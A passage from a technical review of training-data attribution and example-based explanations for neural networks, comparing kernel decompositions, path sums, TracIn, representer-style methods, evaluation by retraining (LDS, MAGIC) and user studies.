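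In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) object that real training takes steps of finite size. They make the sum exact by averaging the test input's Jacobian along the straight line between the parameters before and after each step, while keeping the training Jacobians at their values before the step. In the two-parameter network, suppose one step raises both parameters from 1 to 1.2, so the output at x = 1 rises from 1 to 1.44. Using the Jacobian before the step gives a rise of 0.40, while using the average Jacobian gives exactly 0.44. In practice, the average is approximated using points along the line. On MNIST, the sum reproduced a convolutional network's predictions well with 200 points per step, but not with one.

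To obtain a true kernel machine, Bell and colleagues treat the final conversion to log probabilities as part of the network. The loss for a training example is then minus the output for its correct class. The slope of this loss never changes, so the weight is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others throughout training. This removes the test input from the weights by moving the residuals into the kernel. For a 9 with predicted probability p, the derivative of log p is (1 − p)J(x), which contains the residual. The weights contain only the labels, so a boundary digit gets the same weight as an ordinary one. The rearrangement fails with squared error, because the slope of that loss changes during training.

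The equivalence also requires the untrained network to give the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues arrange by setting the last layer's weights to zero. The kernel treats training inputs and test inputs differently, so the resulting function need not be continuous. Whether we call the network a kernel machine matters little for explanations, however. In either case, the exact path sum gives every training example a term, but it doesn't provide a single informative importance weight that applies to every test image.

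The terms are also not unique, because they depend on the route taken between the two sets of parameters, and Bell and colleagues point out that the straight line is only one possible route. In the two-parameter example, the straight line splits the rise of 0.44 into 0.22 for each parameter, while raising w₁ first and then w₂ gives 0.20 to w₁ and 0.24 to w₂. Training examples that mainly affect w₂ would therefore get more credit when w₁ is raised first, although the network is the same.

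### Path sums for ordinary optimisers

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) extends the exact sum to AdamW, including its momentum, changing learning rates and small batches of data. It divides the trained network's output into the starting network's output, a term for each training example and a term for weight decay. With 10 points per training step, the sum matched 75% of the predictions of a small transformer trained on modular addition. With 100 points, it matched all of them, as it did for two image classifiers.

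The sum is exact, but how it divides credit among the examples is a choice. An example gets credit for its own gradient, but not for its effect on AdamW's rescaling of the steps, which changes how far the other examples move the parameters.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* describes similar changes for the expected output of a network. With momentum, a residual keeps affecting the parameters for several steps, with less weight each time. With Adam, the kernel rescales the derivatives. These results assume smooth networks, so they exclude ReLUs. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) keeps Bell and colleagues' exact sum but does not require a single kernel, which makes the formula more general.

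The main drawback of all these methods is how much computation and storage they need. A full record has one score for every combination of training step, parameter, training example and output. With 1,000 training steps, Immer's small network would have 13.8 billion scores for a single test image. Eichin and colleagues reduce this by adding up scores before storing them or by using only some of the steps. The method still needs the parameters at each step it includes, which most people who want to explain a finished network don't have.

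### TracIn and checkpoints

Training programs often save checkpoints of the parameters at intervals. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, a method that uses these checkpoints to approximate a path sum. TracIn divides up the fall in a test example's loss instead of the output. In the ideal version, training uses one example at a time, and each example gets credit for the change in test loss at the steps that use it. The credits add up exactly to the total fall in loss.

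Two approximations make this practical. The first replaces the actual change in loss with the learning rate times the inner product of the training and test gradients, which also makes it possible to divide credit within a batch. The second adds up these products only at the checkpoints:

TracIn score = Σ_t η_t ∇ℓ_t(x*)·∇ℓ_t(x_i)

Here t indexes the checkpoints, η_t is the learning rate and ∇ℓ_t is the gradient of an example's loss. Each product contains the training residual, the test residual and the neural tangent kernel. With a single checkpoint at the end of training, the score is the contribution multiplied by a constant shared by all training examples. Immer's ranking is therefore the same as TracIn's with one checkpoint, except that the signs may be reversed.

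The first approximation worked well on MNIST, where the predicted changes in test loss at individual steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes. The choice of checkpoints matters more. Scores from a checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than those from the last checkpoint, because the gradients are small once the loss flattens out. On CIFAR-10, mislabelled deer and frogs were more prominent at an early checkpoint, and mislabelled trucks at a later one. Garima and colleagues suggest that the network learns different classes at different times. A ranking computed only at the end of training would not show this, but each extra checkpoint requires another gradient for every training example.

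### Weights on labels

In the earlier example with points A, B and C, dividing the prediction by label gave different terms from dividing it by importance weight. Both divisions come from the formula for the mean, which is k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y when the prior mean is zero. Multiplying the inverse by y first gives the importance weights, which depend on the labels but are the same for every test input. Multiplying it by k* first gives each label a coefficient that depends on the test input but not on any of the labels.

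The two forms can rank even two training points differently. Suppose P has label 3 and Q has label 1. Each has kernel value 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other, and the noise variance is 0.5. A new input x* has kernel value 0.4 with P and 0.8 with Q.

| Training point | Importance weight | Contribution | Coefficient of the label | Label term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

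Both forms predict 0.8. In the first, P accounts for all of it, but in the second, Q has the larger term. Q's importance weight is zero because P's term alone already predicts Q's label of 1. Removing Q therefore leaves the prediction at 0.8, but changing Q's label from 1 to 2 raises the prediction to 1.3. So Q is more important than P when we ask how a wrong label would affect the prediction, even though removing Q would have no effect.

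Label terms also depend on how the labels are coded. If 9s are labeled 1 and 4s are labeled 0, every training 4 has a term of zero, even though it may strongly affect the coefficients of the 9s. If 4s are labeled −1 instead, their terms are nonzero. For a trained network, the coefficients multiply the transformed targets described earlier, not the original labels.

*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* gets label weights for deep networks in a simpler way. The method finds the k training images whose activations at a chosen layer are most similar to the test image's, and predicts their most common label. Each of these neighbours has a weight of 1/k and every other training image has a weight of zero, so with k = 10 the explanation consists of ten images.

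These weights explain the nearest-neighbour vote, not the network's output. The paper reports similar accuracy for the two, but two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on 20% of images. On MNIST, the vote was more accurate than the network for nearly every layer, so the two must have disagreed on some images. The choice of layer also affects the explanation. For a test image of a car, the nearest neighbours in early layers were images with similar colours, while those in middle layers were cars with similar fronts. On CIFAR-10, the vote's accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15 but was close to the network's at layers 16 and 19.

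### Models that imitate the network

A more elaborate approach trains a second model to copy the network's outputs. Akbarnejad, Bigras and Ray (2021), in *GPEX, A Framework For Interpreting Artificial Neural Networks*, fit one Gaussian process to each output of a network. A second set of learned features defines the kernel, and the Gaussian process predicts from a limited number of inducing points. The training objective penalises the squared difference between the two models' outputs, divided by the Gaussian process's variance, so differences count less where the Gaussian process is uncertain.

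To explain a prediction, Akbarnejad and colleagues show the ten training images with the highest kernel values, along with heatmaps of the pixels that make each pair similar. For one photograph of a dog, the heatmaps highlighted its collar, a nearby baby and a human finger, which Akbarnejad and colleagues took as a sign that the network's decision was unreliable. The pattern could instead come from the Gaussian process, because two models can give the same outputs while using different similarities. The display also leaves out the importance weights, as do Immer's lists of kernel values.

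Using a fixed kernel from the network itself removes some of this freedom, because only the importance weights remain to be fitted. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) builds its surrogate models on the neural tangent kernel. If the surrogate is trained on the network's outputs with weight decay, each weight measures the remaining difference between the surrogate's output and the network's output at that training image, not the difference between the network's output and the label. The same is true of the retrained last layer.

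### Networks that predict by weighted averaging

*Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2019) avoids the problem of imitation by changing the network before training. The network turns each image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. The similarity of two images is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between their embeddings. The probability of a class is the new image's total similarity to the training images with that label, divided by its total similarity to all training images.

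For example, suppose the training set contains two 9s at distances 0.5 and 1.5 from a test image, and a 4 at distance 1. Their similarities are 0.78, 0.11 and 0.37, so the probability of a 9 is 0.88/1.25, or about 0.71. The model computes its prediction from exactly these shares, which divide the probability, whereas the earlier sums divide the logit.

The shares are exact only for the final average. The training images also determined the embeddings, so an image with a share of 0.1 may have affected the prediction by more or less than that. Card and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to explain why the model treats two images as similar. Prediction also requires comparing the test image with the stored training embeddings, though they expect this to add little to the running time. The larger limitation is that the approach cannot explain an already trained network.

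### Which decomposition to use

The table compares these methods with the full Jacobian sum.

| Method | Weight | Similarity | What the terms add up to | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Jacobian | Final residual | Jacobians for all parameters | Output minus offset, at a stationary point | A Jacobian for each training example |
| Last layer | Residual, usually after retraining | Final activations | Output of the retrained network | Retraining one layer |
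| Corrected last layer | Residual near the trained weights | Activations, with H⁻¹ between them | Approximately the output, with equal shares included | Inverting H for one layer |
| Path sum | Residual at each step | Jacobians at each step | Change in output, with a separate term for weight decay | Parameters from every step |
| TracIn | Residual at each checkpoint | Gradients at each checkpoint | Approximately the fall in test loss | Several checkpoints |
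| Label weights | Label | Coefficient computed from all inputs | Gaussian process mean | Solving a system with N unknowns |
| Nearest neighbours | Label | 1/k for each neighbour | Share of the vote | Choosing a layer |
| Imitating Gaussian process | Fitted to the network's outputs | Learned kernel | Approximately the output | Training a second model |
| Weighted averaging | Label | Distance between embeddings | The model's own probability | Training a different network |

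In *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) try to narrow the choice with axioms. They prove that any explanation satisfying five of these axioms must give each training example a score of the form α_iK(x_i, x*), where the global weight α_i does not depend on the test input x* and K is a continuous kernel. The axioms concern the scores that training examples get for predictions on one another as well as on a test input.

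| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Self-explanation | If a point has a score of zero for its own prediction, its score is zero for every prediction. |
| Symmetric zero | If one point has a score of zero for another, the reverse is also true, provided that neither has a score of zero for itself. |
| Symmetric cycle | Multiplying the scores around any loop of training points gives the same result in both directions. |
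| Continuity | A small enough change to the test input changes the scores only slightly. |
| Irreducibility | For any set of training points, the table of their scores for one another has a determinant that is not negative. |

The first axiom excludes some path sums. Suppose a training point has a continuous label, and its residual is 0.5 in the first half of training and −0.5 in the second. If its kernel value with itself stays at 4, its score for its own prediction is zero. If its kernel value with a test input is 4 in the first half and 1 in the second, its score for that input is 1.5. The point affected the test output, so anyone who wants to explain how training produced a network has good reason to reject this axiom.

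The two symmetry axioms are also open to question. In a nearest-neighbour vote, an isolated image can have neighbours in a dense cluster without being a neighbour of any of them. That breaks the symmetric-zero axiom but seems a reasonable description of how the vote works. Path sums generally break the cycle axiom because different examples have large residuals at different times. Tsai and colleagues compare the cycle axiom to a conservation law but do not show why training should obey one. TracIn, which they treat as an extension of their framework with several kernels, performed best on one of the four datasets in their tests.

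Continuity and irreducibility serve mainly to guarantee that K is a valid kernel, but irreducibility as stated is too strict for that purpose. For a single training point, it requires the point's score for itself not to be negative, which rules out the negative weights that the theorem allows. In the three-point model, the point at −1 contributes −0.382 to its own output, so Immer's contributions break the axiom even though they have the form α_iK(x_i, x*).

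Dividing a prediction into terms of the form α_iK(x_i, x*) still requires choosing the weights and the kernel. Contributions, last-layer terms and influence functions all have this form. So do the label terms in the example with P and Q, where the global weights are the labels and the kernel is 0.625 between each point and itself and 0.125 between P and Q.

Tsai and colleagues have a sixth axiom, efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the output. It is not a premise of the theorem, and Immer's contributions satisfy it only when the offset is zero. Adding it would not settle the choice between P and Q, because both sets of terms add up to 0.8.

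## How example-based explanations have been tested

Axioms do not determine which decomposition to use, so researchers also compare the methods by experiment. These experiments measure different properties because people want different things from an explanation.

| Goal | Typical test |
|---|---|
| The terms add up to the output | Compare their sum with the network's output |
| The terms predict what retraining would do | Retrain on random subsets of the data |
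| The ranking finds bad data | Plant bad examples, or delete some examples and retrain |
| The examples suit the particular test input | Check their class, or count how often the same ones recur |
| The ranking survives a new random seed | Train twice and compare the rankings |
| The examples help a person | Run an experiment with users |

A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, the contributions of ten identical training images can add up exactly to the output, even though removing any one of the images barely changes that output.

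### Adding up to the output

The easiest check is of the total, and the path sum of Eichin and colleagues passed it on three small networks. They also tested whether the individual terms are meaningful, grouping them by parameter instead of by training example. They ranked the parameters of a small MNIST network by the size of each parameter's total and set the lowest-ranked 70% to 99% to zero, leaving the output layer unchanged. The pruned networks were about as accurate as those from a standard method that retrains the network after each round of pruning, and their outputs stayed closer to the original network's. This supports the division among parameters, but the division among training examples could still be misleading.

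A second model that imitates the network will not match it exactly, so it matters how their agreement is measured. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* uses a rank correlation, which compares how the two models order the test inputs by the probability they assign to the correct class. It rejects test accuracy because equally accurate models can make different mistakes. It also rejects the ordinary correlation that Yeh and colleagues used. When most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, that correlation is high if the models agree on which inputs are near 0 and which are near 1, even if they order the inputs within each group differently.

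Models built on approximate Jacobian kernels consistently tracked the original networks by the rank measure. These networks included a CIFAR-10 image classifier and the language model BERT, which classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The most consistent kernel was a cosine that combines the Jacobians of all the classes. Because the weights were newly fitted, the result supports the kernel but not the use of residuals as weights.

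A test of the total cannot show which weights are right when several sets give the same function. The three-point model had four sets of weights that gave identical predictions but very different explanations, and all four would pass such a test.

### Predicting what retraining would do

The usual test of influence is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), introduced by Park and colleagues. It has four steps:

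1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, often containing half of it.
2. Train a new network on each subset and record its output, or its loss, for a test example.
3. Predict each of these results by adding up the scores of the training examples in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, and average it over the test examples.

A score of 1 means that the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order, and a score near 0 means that they are no better than chance. The size of the predicted changes doesn't matter. In the three-point model, leaving out each point in turn and adding up the contributions of the other two at x* = 2 gives 0.203, 0.203 and 1.526, while the refitted outputs are 0.381, 0.381 and 1.350. The order is the same, so the contributions score 1, although they overstate the gap between the subsets by more than a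 third.

The best results come from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which treats the whole training run as a function of the weight each example has in the loss. It differentiates the test loss backwards through every training step, which gives the exact influence function for that run. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data and compared the predicted losses with those of retrained networks. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well. The scores get worse as more data is removed, because the method extrapolates linearly.

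This accuracy applies to a single training run, for which Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the data so that only the choice of training examples can change the result. The older methods in the comparison, TRAK and an approximate influence function called EK-FAC, are designed to predict the average over many runs, which puts them at a disadvantage here. MAGIC needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data weights, and many standard procedures have to be adjusted first.

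For each CIFAR-10 test image, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by differentiating weighted combinations of test examples and estimating the individual scores from a few such runs. On CIFAR-10 and a language model with 92 million parameters, each of the paper's two methods beat the existing alternatives on the objective that method was designed for.

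### How much of a low score is noise

When the seed is not fixed, retraining on the same subset gives a different output each time. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much this lowers the LDS. If λ is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and the test averages R retrainings per subset, then

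measured correlation = true correlation/√(1 + λ/R)

They estimated λ at 3.43 for CIFAR-10, so the seed affected a typical test image's output more than the choice of which half of the data to train on. By this formula, even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 if the network is retrained once per subset, and 0.77 if it is retrained five times. The formula is for the ordinary correlation, but the rank correlation falls similarly. Vary and colleagues estimate the seed's variance from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. This matched the accuracy of the usual five-run test with two to five times fewer retrainings. They trained 12,000 networks to check the correction on CIFAR-10.

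Noise doesn't explain every low score. For GPT-2, an older language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, λ was only 0.39. At that value, a perfect method would score about 0.96 with five retrainings, but EK-FAC, averaged over ten networks, scored 0.464.

Another limit is that adding up scores can miss how groups of examples work together. Suppose a prediction is right only if the training data includes at least one of groups A and B, and at least one of groups C and D. All four groups are equally useful, so they get equal scores, and A and B have the same total as A and C, even though training on A and C gives the right prediction and training on A and B does not. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses a similar example to argue that individual scores can lose information about joint effects, which a model of whole subsets can keep. Any list that gives each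 training example one number has this problem, including a list of contributions.

Park and colleagues also used the LDS in their experiment with cats and dogs, where the product of residual and Jacobian similarity scored very poorly.

### Finding bad data

A ranking of training examples can help find wrong labels even if it doesn't predict the effects of retraining well. The usual test flips some labels on purpose and counts how many a person would find by checking the list from the top. Gradient-based methods often rank each training example by its score for its own prediction. With a single output, this score is proportional to r_i²κ(x_i, x_i).

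With a yes/no label, the size of an importance weight and the training loss both fall as the probability of the recorded label rises, so sorting examples by either one gives the same list. A mislabel test therefore cannot show that importance weights alone are better than the training loss, which every training program already computes. Neither measure detects a wrong label that the model has memorised.

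A test with planted attacks is more demanding. Researchers add "poisoned" training examples that make the network err on certain inputs, and the explanation of such an error should identify those examples. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* reports such a test, which measures the share of flagged examples that are poisoned and the share of poisoned examples that are flagged. Which examples should be flagged depends on the test input, so the kernel matters as well as the weight.

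*PARIS* (Camporeale, 2025) uses contributions to decide which training examples to delete. The task is to forecast an index of magnetic storm strength one hour ahead from solar wind measurements. The data cover 17,200 hours from 100 storms. Extreme values are rare, and a network trained in the usual way predicts them poorly.

The method uses the last-layer sum to divide each prediction among the training examples. It finds the validation example with the largest error and deletes the training example whose term contributes most to that error. Suppose the true index is −300, the network predicts −200, and a training example contributes +5. Without that term, the prediction would be −205, and the squared error would fall from 10,000 to 9,025. After each deletion, the method recomputes the weights with the features fixed, and after each batch of deletions, it retrains the whole network.

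Camporeale tested the method on each of the 20 strongest storms in turn. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in nanotesla, the unit of the index.

| Method | Training data kept | Average error over the storms | Error on the most extreme 1% of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARIS | 26% | 30.3 | 75.0 |
| Ordinary training | 100% | 30.8 | 112.6 |
| More weight on rare values (DenseWeight) | 100% | 29.7 | 97.5 |

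The improvement on extreme values is large, especially with so little data. Overall, PARIS did about as well as ordinary training and had the smaller error on ten of the 20 storms. DenseWeight had a lower overall error than PARIS, although Camporeale concludes that PARIS had the lowest.

It is less clear that the contributions caused the improvement. Camporeale did not compare PARIS with deleting the same share of the data at random, or with deleting most of the quieter hours, which might also improve forecasts of extremes. The paper treats its deletion formula as the exact effect of removing an example, but the formula subtracts a term without letting the other weights readjust. The published algorithm also sets the weights equal to the network's predictions, whereas the derivation requires them to be the residuals divided by the weight-decay strength. Another passage describes solving for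 the weights directly, so the code may not have this mistake.

The comparison with random deletion matters because random choices can be hard to beat. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) discusses Data Shapley, which scores a training example by how much accuracy it adds, averaged over all the subsets it could join. Earlier studies found that keeping the highest-scoring examples is sometimes no better than keeping random ones. Tian and colleagues attribute this to adding up fixed scores. Two near-duplicates can both score highly, although the second adds little once the first is in the set.

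### Examples of the right class, and outliers that top every list

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 ways of ranking training examples on six datasets of images, text and tables. They used three tests, which they regard as minimum requirements:

- In the same-class test, the top training example must belong to the class that the network predicts.
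- The subclass test merges the original classes at random into two new ones, so that cats and trucks might share a label. After training on the merged labels, the top example for a cat must still be a cat.
- In the randomisation test, the ranking must differ from the one that an untrained network gives. Otherwise it does not depend on what the network learned.

The table shows the average success rates for seven of the rankings.

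| Ranking by | Same class | Same subclass | Passed randomisation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of loss gradients | 0.996 | 0.753 | Yes |
| Cosine of last-layer activations | 0.888 | 0.636 | Yes |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 | Yes |
| Inner product of loss gradients | 0.701 | 0.403 | Yes |
| Distance between raw inputs | 0.615 | 0.644 | No |
| Inner product of last-layer activations | 0.579 | 0.284 | No |
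| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 | Yes |

The inner product of loss gradients is the TracIn score with a single checkpoint, so with two classes it ranks the training images by contribution, starting with those that most support the predicted class. In the subclass test, which has two classes, this ranking succeeded only 40% of the time. Comparing raw inputs, which ignores the network, succeeded 64% of the time.

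Hanawa and colleagues traced the failures to a few training examples with very long gradients. In one CIFAR-10 network, the inner product picked the same photograph of a truck to explain the predictions for a cat, a bird and a horse. The cosines between the truck's gradient and theirs were only about 0.3, but the truck's gradient had a length of 112.8, which was enough to give it the largest inner product. A gradient is long when the network fits the example badly, when the network's Jacobian at that example is long, or both. The influence function was even more prone to picking examples with long gradients.

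In 2020, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite proposed a correction called relative influence, which divides each training example's influence by a measure of how much the example affects the model overall. An outlier that shifts every prediction therefore no longer ranks first for all of them. In the tests by Hanawa and colleagues, this correction raised the same-class rate from 0.372 to 0.779. The cosine of loss gradients is based on the same idea but omits the inverse Hessian.

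However, normalising can select training images that barely affect the prediction. The cosine also matched several test trucks to the same training truck. The match is sensible, but the training truck's gradient had a length of 0.0008. The network already fitted this image so well that it contributed very little to any prediction.

The cosine also has a nearly automatic advantage on the same-class test. With two classes, the residuals of two examples have the same sign if their labels match and opposite signs if they differ. The cosine is therefore positive within a class and negative between classes, as long as the Jacobians point in broadly similar directions. Hanawa and colleagues gave a similar explanation for several classes, and found that the residuals alone did no better than chance on the subclass test.

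Failing the same-class test doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, either. In the three-point model, the point at −1 has the label "no" but is tied for the largest contribution to the "yes" prediction at x* = 2. An explanation that cites this point describes the model correctly, even if a user would find it odd.

### One list for a whole class

Sui and colleagues found that last-layer explanations often give the same few training images for every test image in a class. *Data-Centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu, 2024) offers a replacement called HD-Explain and two ways to measure this repetition.

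HD-Explain describes each image by how the log probability of its class changes with each pixel and by the log probabilities of all the classes, rather than by a parameter gradient. It combines these descriptions with an ordinary kernel on the images themselves. Each description is about as long as the image, so it takes far less memory than a gradient for 11 million parameters.

The first measure is the hit rate. Sarvmaili and colleagues added a little noise to a training image and used the result as a test image, so the best explanation should be the original. In more than 300,000 such trials on photographs, house numbers and two kinds of medical image, HD-Explain found the original over 80% of the time. Influence functions, Yeh and colleagues' last-layer method and TracIn each found it at most 10% of the time.

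The second measure, coverage, is the number of different training images shown divided by the total number of places in the lists. If 1,000 test images get three training images each, a coverage of 10% means the 3,000 places hold 300 different images. The older methods had coverage between 10% and 50%, and HD-Explain's was substantially higher.

These numbers confirm that last-layer lists are repetitive, but not that HD-Explain is more faithful. A search for the training image with the closest pixels, without using the network, would also find the original of a slightly noisy image nearly every time. HD-Explain's kernel includes a direct comparison of the images, and its hit rate fell when the test images were mirrored instead, which changes most of the pixels. The older methods were also restricted to the last layer, so the comparison did not include the full Jacobian kernel.

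Contributions could score badly on the hit rate even if they describe the network accurately. If the network fits the original image almost perfectly, the image's residual is close to zero, and so is its contribution to the prediction for the noisy copy. A few boundary images may also supply most of the sum for many test images, in which case a faithful list would be repetitive.

### New seeds and longer training

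Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Accuracy also depended on weight decay and varied between test examples. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that part of the disagreement comes from comparing the estimates with networks retrained from random parameters. Influence functions describe how a trained network would change if it stayed close to its current parameters and predictions, but a retrained network may end up with different ones. Incomplete training adds further error.

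Even a ranking that is accurate for one run may not hold for another. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal procedures and computer code. The models had to solve problems that combined addition and multiplication in an order that never appeared in training. Lee and colleagues used MAGIC to score blocks of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) by their effect on the loss for these problems.

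When the seed, batch size or optimiser changed, the rank correlations between the old and new scores for the same blocks were between −0.01 and 0.09, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped little more than by chance. So a statement such as "this block taught the model to add" would have been true of one run and not of the next, even though the scores had predicted the results of retraining well within their own run.

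Patterns for whole formats did carry over. Worked examples and single facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common in both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. In a separate experiment on a model that was just starting to solve the problems, Lee and colleagues deleted one format at a time and continued training. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of data at random. Without single facts, it solved 126. Worked examples have the same layout as the test problems, so some of their effect may come from the layout rather than the arithmetic.

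The length of training also matters. For a model with 86 million parameters, scores had an LDS of up to 0.99 for 25 training steps and −0.08 for 400 steps, although the 400-step runs also used smaller batches. Over the full 30,518 steps, the derivatives grew until 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite numbers. Limiting this growth fixed the overflow, but the LDS was still only about 0.2.

There is some evidence that the kernel itself is more stable, at least within a single run. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) tracked the neural tangent kernel while fine-tuning large language models. The kernel changed in size, but the cosine between its table of values at the start and later in training showed that the table's direction stayed almost the same. This is enough to approximate the course of training with the initial kernel. It is weaker evidence that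 rankings are stable, because the cosine can stay high when the order changes. For example, the lists (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine of 0.995 but rank the two training examples in opposite orders of similarity.

The obvious way to test Immer's lists is to train the small network ten times on the same 3,000 digits and count how many of the eight images recur. This would take little computing, and without it we don't know whether the lists reflect the data or only one training run.

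### Whether the examples help people

None of the tests so far involved users. Hanawa and colleagues justify the same-class test by citing research on "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to ignore an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. An explanation that justifies "cat" with a picture of a dog looks like a mistake, so users may stop trusting a correct prediction. This is a reason to want plausible examples, but they can also make people trust a wrong prediction.

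In a 2003 study by Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, cited by Hanawa and colleagues, users had more confidence in predictions explained by similar cases than in those explained by features. In *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa and colleagues, 2021), participants received advice on managing diabetes from a system that explained it with rules, with examples, or not at all. Both kinds of explanation made people more likely to follow the advice, even when it was wrong. Neither improved their performance on the task compared with no explanation. The rules slightly improved their understanding of the system, but the examples did not.

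Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied a game in which a network guesses what people are drawing. When the network failed to recognise a drawing, some players saw other people's drawings of the intended object. These players felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable, but this does not show that they could predict its behaviour better.

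These studies tested explaining by examples in general, and none of them chose the examples by residuals and Jacobians. To test whether Immer's lists help, one could show people a digit with eight training images and ask them to guess whether the network misclassifies it. Some participants would see the training images with the largest contributions, and others would see the nearest ones by pixel distance. If both groups guessed equally well, using the Jacobians would not have helped the participants.

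### Large language models

Most of the tests above use networks small enough to retrain hundreds of times. For large language models, researchers need a substitute for retraining. Li and colleagues, who applied their compressed gradients to a model with 70 billion parameters, use the tail-patch score. To compute it, they take the training texts that a method ranks highest for a given answer, train the finished model on them for one more step, and measure how much more probable the answer becomes.

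On models small enough for both tests, Li and colleagues found that the tail-patch score and the LDS rose together across most methods, the exception being ranking by the similarity of internal representations. But the tail-patch score tests only the top of the list, and it favours methods based on gradients, because it measures the effect of one small gradient step, which an inner product of gradients predicts. A contribution could do well on this test and still be a poor guide to what would happen if the text had been missing from the start.

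The strongest evidence from actual retraining is for Gemma-2B, where Ilyas and Engstrom tested only the influence of fine-tuning data and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Lee and colleagues tested models trained from scratch with up to 152 million parameters, but their scores were reliable only over short stretches of training. Eichin and colleagues report that their path sum accurately represents a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, but this tests the total, not the contributions of individual training texts.

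The closest test of Immer's sum on a language model is a baseline in the study by Lee and colleagues. They took the inner product of loss gradients at a single checkpoint, which contains the same residuals and Jacobians as a contribution, and used it to predict the same retrained models as MAGIC. The baseline's LDS was close to zero, while MAGIC's ranged from 0.57 to 0.99. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sum, because the sum is exact only at a stationary point and these models were still learning. But large language models are usually still learning when training stops, having seen most of their training text only once or a few times. None of these studies tested the full sum, with matching weight decay and a reported offset, on a language model that had reached a stationary point.
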